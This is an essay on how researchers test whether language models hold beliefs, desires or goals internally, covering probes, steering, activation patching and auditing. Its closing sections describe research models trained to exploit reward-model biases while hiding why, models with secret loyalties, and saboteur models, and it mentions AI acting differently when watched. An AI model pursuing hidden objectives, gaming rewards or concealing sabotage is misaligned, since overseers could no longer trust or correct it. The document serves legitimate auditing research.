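In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic identified directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Gilg and colleagues, the researchers compared the model's average activations across stories written to involve different emotions, and showed that the directions influence what the model writes.

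A direction found in this way might describe a situation, evaluate it or do both. If a model reads about a frightened burglar, a "fear" direction could become active because the burglar is afraid. If a user cheerfully says he is about to mix bleach and ammonia, nobody in the text is afraid, so the same activity would look more like an evaluation of the danger. Either interpretation could explain why the direction influences what the model writes, since a description of a character's mood also affects how a story continues. The case that the direction both describes and evaluates would be stronger if it responded to the danger and strengthening it made the model more likely to warn the user.

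Work on simpler emotional directions suggests that valence alone may not drive behaviour. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) built a valence axis from short passages about nine emotions. Adding it to the activations could steer Llama and Mistral models but not Qwen or Gemma models, although he could read valence from all of them. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports that removing such an axis from Qwen3-4B barely lowered a retrained probe's score for distinguishing positive from negative sentiment (from 0.909 to 0.907), so the model also represents that information elsewhere. Lu and colleagues did steer Qwen and Gemma models with the valence-assent axis. The models and tests differ, but the contrast suggests that their axis may affect answers through assent rather than valence.

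## Testing whether a representation tracks something and drives behaviour

Suppose researchers find a direction in a language model's activations that predicts which tasks the model will choose. Before concluding that this direction is a state that can be accurate or inaccurate and also drives the model's behaviour, they have to establish four things.

1. The activations carry information about some property, such as how good a task is. A probe can seem to show this when it has only learned to recognise certain words.
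2. The state represents that property and not another one that accompanies it in the data. A direction for good tasks might really be a direction for harmless ones.
3. The network uses the state when nobody is interfering with it. It may contain the information and ignore it.
4. The network uses the state as a belief, as a goal or as both. A state in any of these roles can change the output, so a change in the output doesn't settle which role it has.

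### Conditions for belief and desire

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling a language model's internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that what a probe reads from the model's state is mostly true on questions whose answers we would expect the model to know. Accuracy alone doesn't show that the probe tracks truth, because other properties coincide with truth on any usable set of questions, such as being true and easy to check online, or being something most Westerners believe. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined a truth probe whose accuracy on common facts was above 80%. Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not", even though they had trained it on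 some other negated sentences.

Coherence means that the readings fit together. A state that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. Researchers can test this without knowing which statement is true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent state would not mark both the claim that it does and the claim that it doesn't as true. However, a state that tracked what is true in a consistent piece of fiction would also pass this test.

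Uniformity means that the same way of reading the model's internal state works for every subject, including cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for the researchers' benefit, since a model could track the truth differently for each subject.

A model uses a state if it relies on that state when it produces its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella over a newspaper for a walk in the rain. If researchers shift its state for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state. In general it is hard to say how a belief should affect the output, because that depends on the model's goal, and a true belief is as useful for deceiving someone as for advising them honestly.

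A desire-like state must also drive behaviour, but researchers can test its accuracy only if a theory of desire specifies what would make it correct. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that beliefs and desires both require internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They find language models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. Friedman and Duede discuss a more specific condition, that a system with a desire tends to do what would satisfy that desire if the system's beliefs were true. Researchers can therefore test for a desire by changing a model's beliefs about how to get something and checking whether it changes its method but keeps the same aim.

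### Believing that something is so or wanting it to be so

Chalmers describes two common ways of working out what a state represents. One is to look at what the state correlates with in the world, and the other is to look at how the system uses it. If a unit responds to cats, and strengthening it makes a system talk about cats or look for them, the unit probably has something to do with cats. But it could reflect either a belief that a cat is there or a goal of finding one. Chalmers notes that probes suit beliefs better than goals, because researchers can train a probe on facts they already know, but they seldom know a network's goals independently.

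He proposes a long-term aim called thought logging, in which a second system examines a network's computations and lists its attitudes over time. In his example, a chess player's log records the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. The log can't be complete, because anyone who believes one thing also believes endless trivial consequences of it. It might instead cover only attitudes active at the time. DQN would be awkward to log in this format because a single value estimate serves as both the credence and the goal of making the move.

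To separate a belief from a goal with the same content, we need a situation in which they lead to different actions. Suppose a language model controls a greenhouse window with two buttons, marked "open" and "close". Researchers find a state in the model that seems to mean "the window is open".

| What happens | If the state is a belief | If the state is a goal |
|---|---|---|
| A gardener opens the window on a frosty night | It gets stronger | It stays weak |
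| The greenhouse overheats with the window shut | It stays weak | It gets stronger |
| Researchers strengthen the state on a frosty night with the window shut | The model presses "close" | The model presses "open" |
| They do the same after telling the model that someone has swapped the buttons' wiring | The model presses "open" | The model presses "close" |

The swapped buttons rule out a mere trigger, which would make the model press the same button whatever it knew about the wiring.

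A besire of the kind Bromwich defends would have a different content, such as "it would be good for the window to be open". It would weaken if the model read a forecast of frost, and strengthening it would make the model open the window. But an ordinary goal that the model had derived from its beliefs, like the goal of moving the queen in Chalmers's log, would behave in the same way. To tell the two apart, researchers would also have to ask the model whether opening the window would help the plants. If an intervention changed the model's answer without changing which button it pressed, or the reverse, the model would have two states. If every intervention changed both, that would favour a single state, though researchers might just not have found the right intervention.

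### What each method shows

A successful probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one safeguard, a control task that gives words random labels. If a probe learns the random labels as well as the real ones, its success may come from memorising words. A probe can also detect a real state of the network that isn't the one researchers were looking for. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) builds on experiments in which researchers told models to answer factual questions truthfully or deceptively, and probes could predict the model's answer in both cases. Someone who tested such a probe only on truthful answers could easily mistake it for a truth detector.

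A baseline that uses only the text shows how much of a probe's accuracy the wording could explain. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether models represent what people want when they share something they have made. In each pair of messages, one sender hinted at wanting recognition and the other asked for criticism, but both ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Kwon wrote eight versions of each opening and tested the probe on versions not used to train it. At layer 24 of the small model Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was right every time, while a classifier that only counted words did no better than guessing (48%). In another version of the experiment, the wording revealed the answer, and the probe's accuracy at layer 6 was 100% instead of 74%.

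Beating a baseline doesn't show that the model has a special state of its own, because the baseline may extract too little information from the text. A word-count baseline is much easier to beat than the text encoder that Gilg and colleagues used.

Another check keeps the item fixed and changes its context. If the state changes, it isn't just a label for the item. But a new context usually changes several things at once, and researchers may attribute the change in state to the wrong one. In a harder version of Kwon's experiment, the senders never said what they wanted. One mentioned that the object was a birthday present for their mother, and another mentioned that it was going into a portfolio. The birthday message is also warmer, so Kwon varied warmth and intent separately. A probe trained on warm messages identified the intent in neutral ones 63% to 83% of the time, depending on the model.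 The probe was therefore detecting more than warmth, but what it learned carried over only partly to neutral messages.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. In the best-known example, which Chalmers discusses, Meng and colleagues corrupted a model's activations for the words "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer output "Paris" as the tower's location. They then restored the original activations a piece at a time to find which ones brought the answer back. When they retrained the layer that mattered most, the model output "Rome" instead, and it also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

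Patching shows that something in the activations copied at that point in the network affects the output, but not that the belief is stored there. When given "Rome has a tower called" to complete, the edited model didn't name the Eiffel Tower, which it should have done if its belief had changed. Patching also copies everything else that differed between the two runs.

A large enough push in almost any direction can disturb a model's output, so researchers should compare steering along a chosen direction with equally large pushes in random directions. When the sender of a message wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B withheld unrequested feedback 65% of the time, and steering raised this to 98%. Kwon then steered the replies to 24 messages both towards criticism and towards recognition, and counted how many more offered feedback when steered towards criticism. The difference was 14 replies for the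 intent direction and at most 13 for any of 48 random directions. In a larger Qwen model the figures were 16 and 15, so the intent direction beat the best random one by only one reply in each model.

The control also mattered on a different question, whether someone describing a problem wanted sympathy or a solution. Steering also seemed to help with this, producing differences of 6 and 11 replies in two models. But the strongest random directions produced larger differences, of 19 and 16, so Kwon recorded the experiment as a failure.

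Even a well-controlled steering result doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction, as Gemma's choices between tasks illustrated, or that the direction means what its label suggests. Among people who asked for criticism, steering towards recognition cut the share who received any from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in another. Kwon points out that the recognition direction is nearly perpendicular to one fitted to feedback itself, but steering along it still seems to act at least partly like an instruction not to criticise.

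### Information that a model does not act on

Kwon's probe identified the sender's intent perfectly in all six models tested, but some models acted on it much less often than others. In three models, 57% to 65% of replies respected a wish for recognition, compared with 82% to 93% in the other three.

The information also seems to be present before it affects behaviour. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was perfectly accurate, but steering there barely changed the model's behaviour. Steering four layers later made every reply respect the sender's wish. Kwon didn't run the same comparison on information that the models do act on, so this delay may be normal.

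These results count against reading motivation from a probe, and they fit the Humean view that beliefs alone don't motivate action. The probe had detected something like a belief about the sender, but how it affected the model's behaviour depended on the rest of the system, including its instructions. An explicit instruction to respect the sender's intent raised Qwen2.5-3B's figure to 93%. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%, apparently because the model treated it as permission to help.

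### Representations that change during a conversation

Most probes are trained on short, isolated prompts. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to them later in a conversation. They gave a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 yes-or-no questions with both possible answers, and found a direction in its representations that separated true answers from false ones. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, false answers scored as true along that direction.

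The direction might have represented which answer was called for, so Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new one that also worked on opposite day. They then replayed one conversation in which a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious and another in which it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Scores for basic scientific facts stayed roughly the same, but scores for questions about the conversation's subject reversed, and the model's own answers changed as well.

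| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% (either conversation) |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the scores flipped depending on which side was speaking. Science-fiction stories changed the scores much less. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think the model was playing a role and hadn't changed its beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues found that giving Llama-3.3-70B a role barely affected how it represented truth, so the reversal may depend on the model, or on whether it has already spoken in character during the conversation.

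The experiment covered only a few conversations, and because the researchers read the activations after the model had answered, they couldn't easily test whether the state caused the answer. In separate tests that steered the model before it answered, the same direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. A probe or steering direction that works on the first message may therefore give misleading results on the tenth.

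Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether belief requires stability over time. A belief should change in response to evidence. But a change of speaker in a scripted argument isn't evidence about consciousness, so a state that flips with the speaker doesn't behave like a belief about consciousness.

### Whether to start from behaviour

Friedman and Duede think this sort of fragility affects the whole attempt to find beliefs and desires inside language models. They use Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. A barrister may accept in court that her client is innocent, and act on it, without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across settings, while what someone accepts depends on what is at stake. Both can be coherent and guide action, so a probe could easily mistake one for the other. The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found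 look more like changes in what the model accepted than in what it believed.

Researchers can also read their own concepts into a network. In work on the board game Othello, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled the squares by colour (black or white) or by player (current player or opponent).

Friedman and Duede want researchers to start with behaviour in many different settings, and to use severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. A test for belief, for example, could make mistakes more serious without changing the evidence. They draw on neuroscience, where researchers studied how weakly electric fish respond to signals applied across the whole body. The researchers had to watch the fish hunt to learn that signals from prey reach a much smaller part of the body. When they used such signals in experiments, they found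 a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

The best reply is that different motives can produce the same behaviour. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, give the example of a corporate spy who does his job well while pursuing another agenda. Watching him work in more settings may not help if he knows when he is being watched, a problem that Friedman and Duede also raise for AI systems. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods have some value, so the disagreement is mostly about whether behavioural or internal methods should come first. Lampinen and colleagues combined the two by varying the conversation and measuring the activations each time, which is a large part of what Friedman and Duede ask for. It is easier to judge whether internal methods add anything when someone already knows the system's objective.

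### Goals that researchers planted

Marks and colleagues created such a case by giving a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden goal. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the biases and for not revealing why it did so.

The model also began to exploit the other five biases, which training had never rewarded. When a news article in the prompt reported a new reward-model bias, the model sometimes exploited that too, and did so more than when the article attributed the bias to, say, mathematicians. This is good evidence that it was aiming at whatever reward models score highly, and hadn't just learned 47 habits. We would also expect this of a desire, because new information about what reward models score highly changed the model's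 behaviour but not its aim. Its beliefs about reward models were false but still guided its behaviour. However, Marks and colleagues define an objective by behaviour across many settings, so the result doesn't require a single internal state that represents the goal.

Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to explain why the model ended poems with verses about the poem itself, and to list more than 90% of the biases.

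| Team | What it could use | Result | Researcher-hours to the key discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Found the goal | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Found the goal | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Found the goal | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Failed after more than 70 hours | – |

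The key discovery was the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the training texts the teams received. Team 1 found them by entering a sentence about an AI model with concerning behaviours and looking at which features became active. Marks and colleagues then put the same sentence into an ordinary search tool that had no access to the model, and one of the invented documents came up as the twentieth result. The features may therefore have responded only to the topic, so the discovery is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first seemed.

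Other results are harder to explain that way. Features related to the biases were also active when the model read a recipe with unnecessary chocolate, a case where a search usually failed. But steering with some of these features made the biased behaviour less likely, and Marks and colleagues couldn't explain why.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a public copy of the model so that others could test their methods on it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An automated investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, a guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many openings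 for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Sparse autoencoders hardly helped, and steering the target towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%.

This supports Friedman and Duede on a practical point, since the investigator found more by varying prompts than by examining the model's internals. But it only had to name a behaviour, not show what caused it. Its tools also sometimes produced useful evidence that it failed to interpret, so a better investigator might learn more from them.

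Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's pre-deployment auditing procedure on five models, three of which had been trained to sabotage the company. None had been trained to hide the sabotage. A researcher working with an automated auditor correctly classified all five models within two hours. The auditor's summary and average scores revealed only one of the saboteurs, because clear examples of sabotage got lost among thousands of transcripts.

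A method that fails to find a planted goal probably shouldn't be trusted to find an unknown one. Finding it is weaker evidence that the method would work on an unplanned goal. The three teams that found the planted goal did so through documents that spelled out the biases, whereas an unplanned goal could come from thousands of small rewards, with nothing in the data that describes it. In *AuditBench*, models trained on documents about a behaviour were much easier to investigate than models trained on examples of it, so a method that finds one planted behaviour may fail even on another planted one. An unplanned goal could be easier to find in one respect, since nobody would have trained the model to conceal it.

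Experiments with planted goals can't show whether an ordinary chatbot has an overall objective. Marks and colleagues knew that their model had one and could state it in a sentence, but an ordinary chatbot may have only habits and narrower aims, in which case an audit that finds no goal might be correct. To estimate how often a method finds goals that aren't there, researchers would need to try it on many models without planted goals, and the sabotage experiment had only two.
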